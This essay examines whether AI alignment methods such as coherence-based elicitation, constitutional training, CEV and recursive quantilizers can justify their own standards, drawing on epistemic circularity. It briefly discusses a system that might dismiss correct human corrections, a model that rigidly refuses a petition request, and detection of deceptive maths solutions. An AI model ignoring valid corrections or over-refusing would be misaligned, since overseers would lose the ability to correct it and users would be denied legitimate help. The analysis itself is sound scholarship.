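1. It labels a few claims at random, typically eight, and repairs any contradictions.
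2. It picks another claim, which may already have a label, and gives it the label that the model finds most probable given the rest.
3. If two labels now contradict each other, it tries the consistent combinations for that pair and keeps the best.
4. It keeps the change if U rises. If U falls by an amount d, it keeps the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T shrinks as the search goes on.

Because of the last step, the program accepts some changes for the worse, especially early on. The formal model of reflective equilibrium never does this, so it could get stuck on a view that wasn't the best available.

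Wen and colleagues then had Llama models learn from the labels and measured their accuracy on new examples:

| Task | Accuracy with the method's labels | Accuracy with labels from people or an answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Marking solutions to school mathematics problems | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Telling true answers from common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies | 68.0% | 65.5% |
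| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% |

In the third row, crowdworkers supplied the comparison labels, one for each example. A test answer counted as correct if it matched the majority of four people. The method therefore predicted majority opinion better than ordinary human labels did. This is remarkable, but it doesn't mean that the method was better than people at identifying what was harmless. In the last row, people who tried the task were right only about 60% of the time.

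Wen and colleagues also trained a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, using preferences that the method had labelled. On average it did as well as an assistant trained with Anthropic's human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. Another Claude model did the scoring, so the result may partly reflect standards that the two models share.

The method fails when the model doesn't already have the concept that people want. Wen and colleagues showed this by pretending to like only poems that mention the sun. When they asked the model which of two poems was better, it did no better than guessing. The model had no information about this taste, and making its answers consistent could not reveal it.

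### Finding the wrong standard

A model may also have the right concept but settle on a more prominent one. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) asked models whether statements from a fact-checking website were accurate. With almost every method they tried, the labels followed the statements' political leaning more closely than their accuracy. In mathematics, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions.

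Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues did not test Wen's search in their comparison, *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. They included a related method that needs less compute, in which a model repeatedly relabels examples using its previous labels as a guide. They report that this method's labels are about as accurate as those from Wen's search.

Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematics solutions with contested liberal and conservative opinions. They wanted extreme scores for the mathematics and intermediate ones for the opinions, but the methods gave both about equally extreme scores. Someone who thinks there are moral truths might object that some opinions deserve a high score. Even so, it is worrying if a model that labels its own values can't distinguish partisan opinions from mathematics.

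*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* reports more encouraging results. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) used Wen's method to work out what particular groups think. A model labelled survey answers as people from a given country or political group would, without seeing any of their real answers, then used these labels as examples to predict the group's answers to other questions. This worked as well as giving it the group's real answers. Accuracy was 71.7% with the model's labels and 71.2% with real answers for 13 countries, and 81.9% and 81.0% for Democrats, Republicans and independents. When the researchers swapped in labels that were equally accurate but less coherent, accuracy dropped by about eight points on both surveys.

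Mahbub and colleagues connect this to reflective equilibrium, but the same search found one coherent outlook for Democrats and another for Republicans, and provided no way to choose between them. A team using it to set a value target would have to decide whose outlook to ask for.

The method did badly for Nigeria, perhaps because Nigerians wrote little of the training text. Mahbub and colleagues then chose four questions on which the model was least certain, held their labels fixed at Nigerians' real answers, and reran the search. Accuracy rose by more than 30 points to 70%, compared with 42% when the four questions were chosen at random. The original labels had scored higher for coherence despite being less accurate, and correcting them took answers from Nigerians.

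### Why coherence helps, and when to stop

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why these methods work. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the log probability that a pretrained model gives the whole set, which is close to Wen's mutual predictability. In the paper's example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% use no mayonnaise and split evenly between mustard and something else on burgers, and between ketchup and something else on fries, so each of their four combinations accounts for 17.5% of people. Mustard is more popular than mayonnaise on burgers, and ketchup is more popular on fries, at 35% each. But mayonnaise on both is the most common combination, so it is the most coherent.

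This is harmless with sauces, but with moral views the most coherent set could belong to the largest faction that agreed on everything, even if 70% of people rejected every part of it. A search for the most coherent set of answers might therefore do something very different from CEV, which was supposed to act on wishes that nearly everyone shares.

Qiu and colleagues prove that favouring coherent answers guarantees a minimum accuracy, and that the guarantee is strongest when the pretrained model closely matches the source of the right answers. They caution that the strongest guarantee may not come with the best results in practice.

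They also found that coherence can expose deception. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to hard mathematics problems, and deceptive ones meant to be wrong but convincing. A very small model rated the deceptive solutions higher when it judged them directly, but the honest ones scored higher when it measured how well solutions to related problems fitted together. The model was far too weak to solve the problems itself.

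Critics may object that conspiracy theories are coherent too. Qiu and colleagues reply that a pretrained model has learned so much about the world that most false systems would contradict some of it. They add that people recognised slavery as wrong partly because it was inconsistent with universal human rights. This example supports their argument less than it seems to, because slaveholders could also restore consistency by giving up equal rights. Alexander Stephens, the vice-president of the Confederacy, did this in 1861 when he declared that the American founders were wrong to believe the races were equal.

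To improve a model's values rather than its factual answers, Qiu and colleagues suggest measuring coherence with a model that is already aligned. This might work well, but it brings back the circularity objection, because somebody must first decide which values to train into the aligned model. They also warn that if that model's values are slightly wrong, pursuing coherence could greatly magnify the error.

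In one experiment, a small model revised its answers to 100 mathematics questions over 40 rounds, each time using its other answers as a guide. Average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. But accuracy in each run's best round, usually about halfway through, averaged 45.9%, so many runs had got worse by the end. Qiu and colleagues recommend stopping early. This is sensible if someone can check the answers, but a team that used coherence because it had no answer key for ethics wouldn't know when to stop.

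### Training on a written constitution

Companies that train AI models usually tell them more about the desired values than these experiments do. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, introduced constitutional AI, which trains a model on a written list of principles. In outline, it has two stages:

1. The model answers a request, criticises its answer in the light of one of the principles, and rewrites it. It then trains on the rewritten answers.
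2. The model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better follows a principle. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict these choices, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

People write the principles, but the model does most of the judging. Wen and colleagues suggest using their search to make the choices in the second stage, while people check that the model has understood the principles as intended.

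The philosopher Matthew Brophy (2025, *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*) thinks this kind of training looks a lot like wide reflective equilibrium. He points out that developers start with messy judgments, filter them, introduce principles to organise them, test the results and repeat the process. He thinks this describes their work better than the idea that they derive good behaviour from a few self-evident axioms. But he acknowledges that constitutional training differs in an important way, by leaving its principles fixed.

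Suppose one of the model's principles is to prefer answers that don't help anyone break the law. A woman asks for help with a petition against her government, in a country that has banned such petitions, and the model follows the principle and refuses. Someone seeking reflective equilibrium would probably decide that the refusal was wrong and amend the principle. Constitutional training, which is methodist in the terms used for Chisholm's problem, treats the refusal as right because it fits the principle, so the model learns to refuse more reliably.

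A model may interpret a principle flexibly, which Brophy compares to the US Supreme Court reinterpreting the Constitution without amending it. The model might read "break the law" as covering only laws that protect people, and so help with the petition. This would often produce better behaviour, but the model's idea of which laws protect people would come from its earlier training rather than from the written principles.

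Principles change between versions of a constitution. In January 2026, Anthropic overhauled Claude's, moving away from a simple list of rules, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*. Publishing a constitution also lets outsiders object to it. *Open Problems With Claude’s Constitution* notes that many readers will point out mistakes, but that the text will also spread through training data, so later models will know if Anthropic changes it.

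If Anthropic's staff revise the principles after seeing how Claude handles difficult cases, they may be seeking something like Rawls's reflective equilibrium. But the equilibrium would be theirs, because they decide which cases count against a principle and which show that Claude needs more training. The woman with the petition can complain about the principle but can't change it. Brophy wants developers to make the principles openly revisable, which would bring the process closer to the philosophers' method, but developers would still have to decide whose objections could change a principle.

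### What Claude's constitution says about ethics

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) runs to 84 pages and is written mainly for Claude itself, according to Mor, Abend and colleagues in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. It doesn't give Claude a theory of ethics. In a passage that thezvi quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Anthropic hopes that Claude, like a person, won't need to answer the hard philosophical questions "before attempting to be deeply and genuinely ethical". Anthropic cares more about how Claude acts in particular situations than about how well it theorises.

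Chisholm, a particularist, would probably have sympathised. Many kind people have no theory of kindness, and if we waited for philosophers to agree, we would never build anything. But the comparison with people is only partly fair, because a person who misjudges a situation usually affects a few others, who may notice and object, whereas a model used by millions can repeat the same mistake in every conversation.

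Anthropic wants Claude to act in ways that people from many ethical traditions would consider "nuanced, sensible, open-minded, and culturally savvy". As with the instruction to make Fred wiser, a language model can follow this only because training has already supplied much of the standard. Anthropic admits, in a passage quoted by Lawfare, that the framework is "not fully neutral across different ethical and philosophical positions".

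Anthropic also plans for the possibility that the standard is wrong. Its constitution gives safety priority over Claude's other values, where safety means not undermining people's legitimate efforts to oversee and correct Claude. According to the passages that thezvi quotes, the main reason is that Anthropic might fail to give Claude good enough values. The constitution also sets some hard limits on what Claude may do. This is close to what a sceptic would recommend, but it depends on the people doing the correcting, who can rely only on their own judgment to recognise when Claude has gone wrong.

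### The outside test that mathematics has

Suppose the ancient Greeks had trained a language model on their own poems and speeches, then used Wen's method to label actions as good or bad. It would probably have labelled a glorious death in battle as good, which would have fitted its labels for courage, honour and shame. Making the labels more coherent might have removed the few doubts some writers had expressed. The method would have found the standard the Greeks already held without showing whether it was right.

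In mathematics, AI systems have an outside test of their work, which they used in 2026 to prove several major theorems. They write each proof in a formal language, and a separate program, the proof checker, tests every step against fixed rules. The checker rejects the proof if even one step in a million is invalid, however plausible the rest is. An AI system can try thousands of doubtful ideas and keep only those that pass. Its sense of what fits together guides the search, but the checker decides whether the result is correct.

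Mathematicians still have to assume that their axioms are true and that the formal statement of a theorem means what they intended, because a proof checker can't verify either. But people can inspect the axioms and the statement before the search for a proof begins, and mathematicians who disagree about whether a theorem is true usually accept the same rules of proof.

Other subjects have outside tests too, though slower ones. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made better judgments after discussing questions with one another. The improvement required models from different families. It could be measured because the answers could be checked against something, such as a physical quantity or an event that later happened. If the same models discussed whether it is good to die gloriously in battle, they might well agree,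 but there would be no result to check their answer against.

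## Whether a procedure can judge and revise its own rules

If nobody can check a machine's moral conclusions against a result, its builders may still hope that it will find and correct faults in its own rules. But it would need a rule for finding faults, and somebody would have to choose that rule too. Every program follows rules from its first step, so it may seem that every machine is a methodist and that only people can use the other answers to the problem of the criterion.

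### Whether every program is methodist

This is true only if "methodist" means anyone who follows a procedure. But as DePaul pointed out, even a particularist follows a procedure when she generalises from cases, so calling her a methodist in that sense would be uninformative.

A computer's processor executes the same basic instructions whether it is running GenEth, which derives principles from an ethicist's verdicts, or a program like Ku's, which starts from a definition. So it is more useful to ask what stays fixed when a program runs. In the formal model of reflective equilibrium, the woman deciding about second trials could give up any of her principles or judgments, which made the program coherentist about trials. It was still methodist about coherence, because it never changed its weights or formulas.

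Robert Amico made a similar complaint about Nicholas Rescher, whose approach he called methodism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rescher starts with a goal, such as believing what is true, and a candidate criterion for reaching it. Suppose a sailor predicts the weather from the colour of the evening sky. If his voyages go well for a season, he still has to show that they did so because his predictions were true, and not because he was lucky. Rescher thought a criterion was justified "only when all the pieces fit together". The sailor could test any criterion this way, but coherence always decides whether it passes, so Amico was right to call the approach methodism. Rescher may not have minded. Rescher thought people could "meet and overcome" the problem but never solve it.

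McCain and Rowley tried to answer this kind of complaint with their example of the driver who kept to a speed limit without having heard of it. They add that someone using reflective equilibrium can even believe it is a good method, as long as her reasoning doesn't depend on that belief.

A programmer who writes reflective equilibrium into a machine is more like the official who sets the speed limit, because she has compared the method with others and chosen it. If she chose it because she thinks it leads to good values, she has assumed a criterion. But she might have chosen it because rival groups would accept it or because the alternatives looked worse, in which case she needn't claim that it is correct. McCain and Rowley's reply can therefore still apply to a programmer who knows exactly which rule she has chosen.

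The programmer's attitude doesn't change what the machine does, though. If the rule stays fixed and nobody can overrule the results, people will live under a methodist system. Her doubts can matter only if the rule can change later.

### Letting the first procedure replace itself

CEV's initial dynamic is supposed to allow its own replacement by finding out what people would prefer to it. The machine would then run whatever code they chose, which might not extrapolate anyone's wishes or even be an AI. Yudkowsky thinks that programmers could work on the initial dynamic for years and that it might make obvious improvements to itself before rewriting itself entirely.

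Yudkowsky admits that programmers still have to supply the initial dynamic, D₀. This procedure determines which procedure people would want next, D₁, and D₁ determines D₂. Each later procedure has the support of the one before it, but D₀ has only its programmers' support. If D₀ treats brainwashing as learning, D₁ will be the procedure that brainwashed people would want.

Yudkowsky tries to limit the damage by keeping one-way steps out of D₀. If a club can change its rules by a simple majority, 51% can pass a rule that all future changes need 90%, and repealing that rule will then take 90%. Yudkowsky found a similar trap in his own draft rules, under which the machine would strike compromises between people's wishes. If people wanted to stop compromising, the machine would only compromise on that too. This is partly why he came to doubt that those rules belonged in the starting program.

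He gives the same reason for not starting with a machine that grants each person a separate wish. People acting together could decide to switch to separate wishes, but separate individuals would have no way to rewrite the rules for how they affect one another. He also worries that extrapolating a six-month-old's mind alone might turn her into something very intelligent that never became human in the usual sense, because nothing in her mind is aimed at becoming an adult. Later generations might see nothing wrong with that, but granting separate wishes from the start would settle the matter before anyone had considered it.

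A collective procedure also makes choices that some of those affected can't reverse. CEV would start with living humans and let them decide whether to include chimpanzees, so the chimpanzees would have no say in the decision.

Yudkowsky wants a starting rule that could correct even its author's worst mistakes. He imagines brilliant, cautious al-Qaeda programmers who are building an AI and sincerely fear ruining the future. They ask what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew who was building the same AI. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, because he wouldn't do it. They need advice he could accept that might still lead him out of his errors, and then they should follow it themselves. Yudkowsky expects them to arrive at something like CEV, and he in turn tries to follow the advice he would give them.

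This is a good way to keep a programmer's convictions out of the starting rule. But the terrorists would agree to the rule because they expect everyone to accept Islam after enough reflection, much as each of Arbital's physicists expected the AI to confirm their figure. Their agreement with Yudkowsky wouldn't show that the rule would correct anybody's mistakes.

Yudkowsky would also want evidence that the machine was better than its programmers at checking whether such a machine works. He generally advises trusting nothing "until you see that it works better than you do". For ordinary software, a team could hide 100 bugs in a program and count how many the machine and the programmers each found. To test the machine's moral judgment this way, the team would have to plant moral mistakes, and it could plant only those it already recognised.

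### Learning with no final standard

Yudkowsky's scheme uses one controlling procedure at a time. Demski wants a machine in which every part can learn from correction, including the parts that process the corrections. He set out this aim in *Learning Normativity* (2020), where "normativity" means correct behaviour, roughly what people express with the word "should".

His main example is learning a language. Children learn English from people who make mistakes, yet learn to recognise those mistakes. Grammar books don't contain all the rules, common usage is sometimes wrong, and native speakers occasionally misjudge a sentence. All three are good evidence about correct English, but none defines it. Demski hopes a machine could learn how to behave from similarly imperfect evidence, and perhaps become better at it than its teachers.

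Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy, who reviewed the proposal for the Alignment Forum, object that language has no single ideal for a learner to approach. Journalists and novelists treat facts differently, for example, and both can be right. The criticism of the example is fair, and the problem is bigger in ethics, where people disagree about whether there is one correct standard.

Demski's main requirements are these:

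- *No perfect feedback.* The machine must be able to decide later that any piece of feedback was wrong. A person might label a picture as 90% likely to be a cat, which leaves room for correction. The machine should also learn what people mean. It might discover that someone gives careless answers just before lunch, or that "weird" sometimes means "unusual" and sometimes "bad".
- *No perfect loss function.* A loss function is a formula that scores a machine's errors during training. Each layer of learning that people add needs a formula of its own, and Demski doesn't expect them to get it exactly right at any level.
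- *Sharing between levels.* People can't comment on infinitely many levels, so what the machine learns at one level has to help at others. For example, a preference for simple explanations is useful for learning what people want and also for learning how to learn it.
- *Feedback on the whole process.* People should be able to object to how the machine reached an answer, even if the answer looks fine, and no part of the machine should be exempt.

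The last requirement rules out the obvious design, an overseer that checks the rest of the machine. In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Demski points out that nothing would check the overseer, which is as likely to go wrong as the parts it oversees. He would rather have the machine's hypotheses judge one another and themselves. But then the machine's confidence in a hypothesis could depend partly on what that hypothesis implies about its own merits. New evidence against one hypothesis would also affect every other hypothesis that the first had supported or opposed. Demski says it is unclear how a machine should keep track of these dependencies.

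### Recursive quantilizers

To show that the requirements aren't impossible to meet, Demski sketched a system built from quantilizers, which are programs that deliberately stop short of finding the highest-scoring option. If a city wanted a plan for its water supply, an ordinary optimiser would search all possible plans for the one with the highest score, which might be a disastrous plan that scores well only because of a flaw in the scoring. A quantilizer would start with the kinds of plan that human engineers would propose, rank them by score, and pick one at random from the top 1%.

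If a plan from the engineers' range has probability c of being catastrophic, and the program picks from the top fraction q of those plans, the chance of a catastrophic choice is at most c/q. For example, if one plan in a million is catastrophic, the risk from choosing among the top 1% is at most 0.000001 ÷ 0.01, or one in 10,000.

The recursive version also uses quantilizers to choose the scoring method and the safe range:

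1. People supply a starting population of candidate systems. Each candidate contains an answer to the task, a way to score other candidates, a safe range to choose from, and a value for q.
2. The program draws three candidates at random. It takes the scoring method from one, the safe range from another, and q from the third, and uses them to pick a new candidate.
3. It does this many times to produce a new population, and repeats the whole process until another round would leave the mix of candidates unchanged.

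The final population is a fixed point of the process. But Demski warns that there will be "lots of crazy fixed points", so people have to steer the process towards a good one by choosing the starting population and giving feedback.

He judged that the design did well at learning on every level without a perfect loss function, but had two serious faults. First, a fixed rule turns each comment from a person into a change in the starting population, so the system will keep treating comments in the same crude way even if it later learns to understand people better. Second, a harmful candidate in the starting population could pick successors that looked innocent but contained subtle flaws, and then disappear. Penalising that kind of candidate in the final population would then achieve nothing.

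Demski's revised design, in *Recursive Quantilizers II*, takes people's feedback literally in the first round and can interpret it more intelligently in later rounds. People can therefore always change where the process starts, but the finished system doesn't have to take every careless remark literally. A separately drawn candidate scores each one, so no candidate judges itself.

This works in the ideal version, where people have given all their feedback before the process begins. In practice, they would watch the system and correct it as they went. Demski acknowledges that a half-trained system might then ignore a correction because it was sure people were mistaken. Its makers want it to discount their errors, but the same ability would let it dismiss a correction that was right.

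The limit on risk also weakens with repetition. If each round used the previous round's choices as its safe range, a risk of one in a million would become one in 10,000 after the first round and one in 100 after the second, and after the third there would be no guarantee. Later rounds might be better at spotting catastrophes, and a comment on the post suggests requiring each new system to have, for example, half the risk of the one before. If the first round had a risk of one in 1,000, the total over any number of rounds would then stay below one in 500. But the program would have to rely on earlier systems to estimate the risk, and one bad estimate could make the later ones wrong too. Demski suspects that quantilizers are the wrong place to start.

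Another commenter asked why a machine should handle feedback at levels so abstract that people never give any. The commenter preferred a machine that falls back on safe behaviour outside an approved list of situations, while people extend the list and fix problems as they find them. Demski replied that people would eventually want to automate each of these improvements, so he was only looking ahead. The commenter's plan seems more practical for now, although it depends on people noticing failures before they become serious.

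A reader of the original proposal suggested that the machine could treat its own source code as a message from its programmers, who chose that code because they expected it to give a good estimate of human values. A machine that understood this could recognise a bug as unintended and act on what the programmers had meant. Demski liked part of the idea but thought it would build in one theory of how people communicate, which the machine might never get beyond. The reader largely agreed, and said there was almost no theory of how a machine could do so. Flint's "conservation of wisdom" principle would predict this difficulty. Jérémy and his fellow reviewers similarly say that a system that accepts feedback about itself would depend heavily on its initial assumptions, though they think a research agenda doesn't need to have solved this already.

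### Stopping when the machine is satisfied

Both Yudkowsky's and Demski's procedures could finish when a further round would change nothing. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong criticises this kind of stopping rule in *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* (2015). Suppose someone keeps revising her moral views until she no longer wants to change them. Her starting values influenced where she ended up, but the stopping rule doesn't refer to them. At the end, she knows only that her present morality is acceptable by its own standards, which would also be true if she had gone badly wrong on the way.

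Armstrong thinks mistakes make this kind of process stop too early. His example is someone trying to reconcile the preservation of human cultures with individual freedom. Dropping one of these values is easier than balancing them, and a value she has dropped is unlikely to return. Suppose a program takes 100 steps to reconcile the two, with a 1% chance at each step of losing one by mistake. The chance that both survive is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A program that has lost one has no conflict left to resolve, so it stops and counts as finished.

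Armstrong's criticism applies less to the formal model of Beisbart and colleagues, which scores the final state partly on how faithful it is to the starting commitments. This resembles one of Armstrong's own remedies, keeping the process from moving too far from where it began. But it would also protect any prejudices among the starting commitments.

He also suggests looking for signs that a process has gone wrong, such as values that have become much simpler than human ones. But a simpler morality can be a better one. A commenter gives the example of someone who applies different moral rules to people of different races. Applying the same rules to everyone would make that person's morality both simpler and more consistent.

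Another reader of *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* replied that self-approval is a necessary condition, which many designs fail to meet, and that nobody regards it as the goal. The reader added that if revising itself step by step causes the trouble, a program could compare many possible stable states instead. This would help with values lost by accident, but the program would need a standard for comparing the states, and self-approval couldn't provide one.

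The makers of a powerful machine have reason to want it to be stable, since they could hardly predict its behaviour if it kept rewriting its goals. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* describes a theorem by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport that a certain idealised agent has no strict preference for modifying itself, provided that its initial beliefs are coherent and it knows every logical truth. Real machines don't know every logical truth, and the paper tries to weaken that assumption. But neither assumption concerns whether the agent's goals are good, so a machine that met both could be stable and still have terrible goals.

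### Testing a gauge with itself

*What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett, 2013) retells the philosopher Jonathan Vogel's example of how little self-approval can prove. Roxanne has no idea whether her car's fuel gauge is reliable, and no other way to check the fuel level. On the first day the gauge reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full. She compares this belief with the reading and concludes that the gauge was right. On the second day it reads "¼", and she reasons in the same way. After ten days she has a record of ten correct readings out of ten, and decides that the gauge is reliable.

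Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Her gauge works, but one that gave random readings would also have scored ten out of ten. Since the result was certain either way, if she began by thinking there was an even chance that the gauge was reliable, she should still think so on the tenth day. *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* mentions the obvious remedy of checking the gauge against a dipstick in the tank.

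Barnett also describes a shorter way to make the same mistake. Raymond visits an island where knights answer every question correctly, knaves answer incorrectly, and fools answer at random. He asks a stranger, "Are you a knight?" and believes him when he says yes. But a knave would also say yes, and so would half the fools. If the three kinds are equally common, the chance that the stranger is a knight rises only from 33% to 40%, and the chance that he is a knave rises just as much. A programmer who asks a machine whether its values are good has much the same problem as Raymond.

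Roxanne's mistake is surprisingly hard to identify. If she may believe on the first day that the tank is full, and she can see that the gauge reads "full", it seems she may also believe that the gauge is right. If she may believe this every day for ten days, she may believe that the gauge made no mistakes in that time, and ten readings without a mistake are good evidence that it is reliable. Some philosophers reject one of these steps, but they then have to explain how she could know that the tank is full and that the gauge reads "full" while doubting that the gauge is right. Barnett thinks she should never have trusted the gauge, because she had no reason to consider it reliable.

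This is the most natural verdict on Roxanne, but it's hard to apply the same standard to everything. The philosopher William Alston considered how people could show that their senses are reliable. They might list many occasions when they saw something correctly, but they would have to use their senses to know that they were correct. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains that this argument isn't circular in the ordinary logical sense, since "the senses are reliable" isn't one of its premises, but people can't regard themselves as justified in accepting the premises unless they already assume the conclusion. If that makes the argument worthless, nobody could have a good argument for trusting their senses, and the sceptic would seem to be right.

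### Whether rule-circularity is harmless

The same issue arises for rules of reasoning. People have often predicted the future from the past and been right, so they conclude that this way of reasoning will keep working. They have used a rule to establish that the same rule is good, which is called rule-circularity. *NMA Reliabilism and a Methodological Version of the Generality Problem* distinguishes this from an argument that lists its conclusion among its premises, which nearly everyone rejects. According to *Pick Your Poison*, some defenders of reflective equilibrium have to accept this kind of circularity, because the only alternative is to beg the question. They may come to trust the method because it led them to believe it was a good one.

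James Van Cleve and Ernest Sosa are among the philosophers who think rule-circularity can be harmless. Van Cleve has argued that we may have to allow even reasoning like Roxanne's, because the alternative is an implausible scepticism. Sosa holds that reliable faculties give people "animal knowledge" before they have thought about those faculties. They can then use this knowledge to work out how their faculties operate and why they are reliable, which gives them "reflective knowledge". An eye specialist, for example, uses her own eyes to study how eyes work, and she clearly learns something by doing so.

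*Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* also defends some circular reasoning. The paper argues that if it were always bad, nobody could give a convincing argument for the reliability of anything, even a car. It is foolish to consult a crystal ball about its own accuracy, and dogmatic to trust a witness just because he says he is reliable. But the paper treats a witness who gives a great deal of testimony differently, which is sensible because a liar who talks for long enough will probably contradict himself, so his testimony can count against him.

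Vogel and Andrew Cling think rule-circularity is vicious. Vogel would forbid it, so that using a rule could never justify believing that the rule is reliable. Alston had been fairly optimistic about what circular arguments could achieve, but Lynch and Silva (2016) argue that letting them justify their conclusions has more serious drawbacks than he realised.

The main reason to side with Vogel and Cling is that bad rules can pass their own tests too. Suppose a gambler follows the rule that whatever hasn't happened for a while is due, and he loses ten roulette bets in a row. Most people would begin to doubt the rule. But if he applies the rule to its own record, a win is due, so he should trust the rule on the next spin. If he had won ten bets in a row, he would have to expect a loss by the same reasoning. His premise about the rule's record is true, and he uses the rule only to infer his conclusion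 from it, so his argument is circular in the same way as the one about predicting the future from the past.

Sosa could answer that circular reasoning helps only people whose rules are already reliable. That excludes the gambler, and it may well be the right account of knowledge. It is less useful to someone who doesn't yet know whether her rule is reliable, because the gambler's reasoning seems just as good to him. The gambler could at least test his rule on the wheel.

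An initial dynamic can have the same fault even without a wheel. Suppose five islanders build a machine to govern them. One owns 60% of the land and the others own 10% each. The machine needs a rule for weighing their wishes, and as in CEV, it uses its current rule to choose the next one. Even after long reflection, the largest landowner wants to weight people by how much land they own, while the other four, including the oldest islander, want one vote each.

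| Rule the machine starts with | Support for weighting by land | Support for one vote each | Rule it uses next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight people by land | 60% | 40% | Weight people by land |
| One vote each | 20% | 80% | One vote each |
| The oldest islander decides | 0% | 100% | One vote each |

If the machine starts by weighting people by land, it will keep that rule however many times it reviews it, even if a programmer chose the rule by accident. Four of the five islanders would object, but under that rule their objections carry only 40% of the weight. One vote each also passes its own test, so passing can't show which rule is better. Failing is more informative. If the machine starts by letting the oldest islander decide, it abandons that rule at the first review.

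The islanders could ask for a harder test, in which a rule must also win under the other rules on the list. Weighting by land would then fail, because it wins only when the machine is already using it, while one vote each would win under the oldest islander's rule as well as its own. But this result depends on which rules are on the list. If someone added one rule that weighted people by the size of their harvest and another that let the person with the biggest house decide, weighting by land might well win under both.

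## Whether different starting points lead to the same result

Depending on its first rule, the islanders' machine could end up weighting people by land or giving each person one vote. If every reasonable first rule had led to one vote each, the programmer could have picked any of them without first deciding what was fair. Likewise, if all reasonable extrapolation procedures led to the same wishes, a programmer could start with any of them.

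Whether different starting points lead to the same result matters for all four answers to the problem of the criterion. If all reasonable starting points did, methodists could start with any reasonable procedure, particularists with different verdicts, and coherentists with rather poor ones, and still end up in the same place. Sceptics could no longer object that the choice of starting point was arbitrary, though they could still ask whether the shared result was correct. But if different starting points lead to different results, whoever chooses the starting point also chooses the result, perhaps without knowing it.

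Even if all reasonable starting points led to the same result, someone would still have to judge which ones are reasonable. A team that excluded every starting point with an unwelcome result would be sure to find convergence among the rest, so it would have to choose the starting points before seeing the results.

### Yudkowsky's attractors

In 2004 Yudkowsky wrote that different first definitions of volition might fall into different "self-consistent attractors", or might all reach essentially the same endpoint. An attractor is a state that a process moves towards from many starting points, as rain falling anywhere in a valley ends up in the same river. If there are several attractors, the result can depend on which definition the process starts from.

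He suggested that CEV could survey the possible first and final procedures to see whether one stood out as best, perhaps by predicting what humane philosophers would think of them. If several remained, each best by its own criterion, he was willing to accept any of them: "Whatever. As long as we end up in a Nice Place to Live." He thought accidents would shape the future anyway, and even a bird chirping outside the programmers' window might have enormous effects.

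This attitude is sensible if all the endpoints are good, since people can enjoy a good future without knowing whether another would have been slightly better. But someone has to judge that they are good, and the survey can't do this neutrally, because the machine would need a procedure for predicting the philosophers' answers and a way to decide which philosophers were humane. The comparison with the bird also understates the problem. A bird doesn't favour anyone, but the islander with the most land could choose the first rule to keep himself in charge.

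### Ten people with the same starting rule

In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) simulated groups of ten people who each sought reflective equilibrium alone, and counted how many different equilibria they reached.

Each case in the simulation consists of five yes-or-no features, which allows 32 possible cases. A rule consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is the share of features in which another case may differ from the central one and still fall under the rule. Some cases come with an intuition that the person should accept or reject them. She considers one case at a time and follows her rule unless it conflicts with an intuition. She then has four options:

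- change the central case, altering as few features as possible
- change the tolerance
- drop the intuition and follow the rule
- set the case aside and judge it later by the rule, without the intuition

A smaller example with four features shows how these options can lead two people to different conclusions. Two sisters are considering when someone acquitted of a crime should stand trial again. In their central case, the new evidence is strong, the crime is serious, the police couldn't have found the evidence earlier, and the acquittal is recent. Both sisters allow a second trial if a case differs from the central case in at most one feature.

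They hear about a murder suspect acquitted thirty years ago and strong evidence that the police overlooked at the time. This case differs in two features, so the rule forbids a second trial, but both sisters feel there should be one. They then consider a man acquitted thirty years ago of stealing a bicycle. The new evidence against him is strong, and the police couldn't have found it earlier. Neither sister has an intuition about him, so each follows her rule.

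| How a sister deals with the murder case | Differences between the bicycle case and her central case | Her verdict on the bicycle case |
|---|---|---|
| She allows two differences instead of one | 2 | Second trial |
| She changes the central case to one where the police overlooked the evidence | 3 | No second trial |
| She changes the central case to one with an old acquittal | 1 | Second trial |
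| She drops her intuition | 2 | No second trial |

The sisters start with the same rule and intuitions and see the same cases in the same order, yet they can reach opposite verdicts. In the simulation, such differences accumulate because nobody reconsiders a case after judging it, and any later change to the rule has to fit the earlier verdicts.

With five features, there are 128 possible equilibria, apart from accepting every case or none. If they were all equally likely, two people would have less than a 1% chance of reaching the same one by luck. Baumgaertner and Lassiter varied what the ten people had in common:

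| What the ten people shared | Different equilibria they reached |
|---|---|
| Little, with different starting rules | Close to ten on average |
| The starting rule | Fewer, but more as the number of intuitions rose |
| The starting rule and a ranking of which features matter most | Slightly fewer |
| The starting rule, the ranking, the order of cases, the share of cases with intuitions, and a usual way of resolving conflicts | Few, and sometimes only one |

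They also tried intuitions organised around one key feature, so that people felt inclined to accept a case only if it had that feature. This helped when people had intuitions about no more than about a tenth of the cases, and made no difference when they had intuitions about more.

People who usually changed the tolerance agreed more often than those who changed the central case, mainly because they had fewer options. But some of them became so strict that they accepted no cases, not even one identical to their central case.

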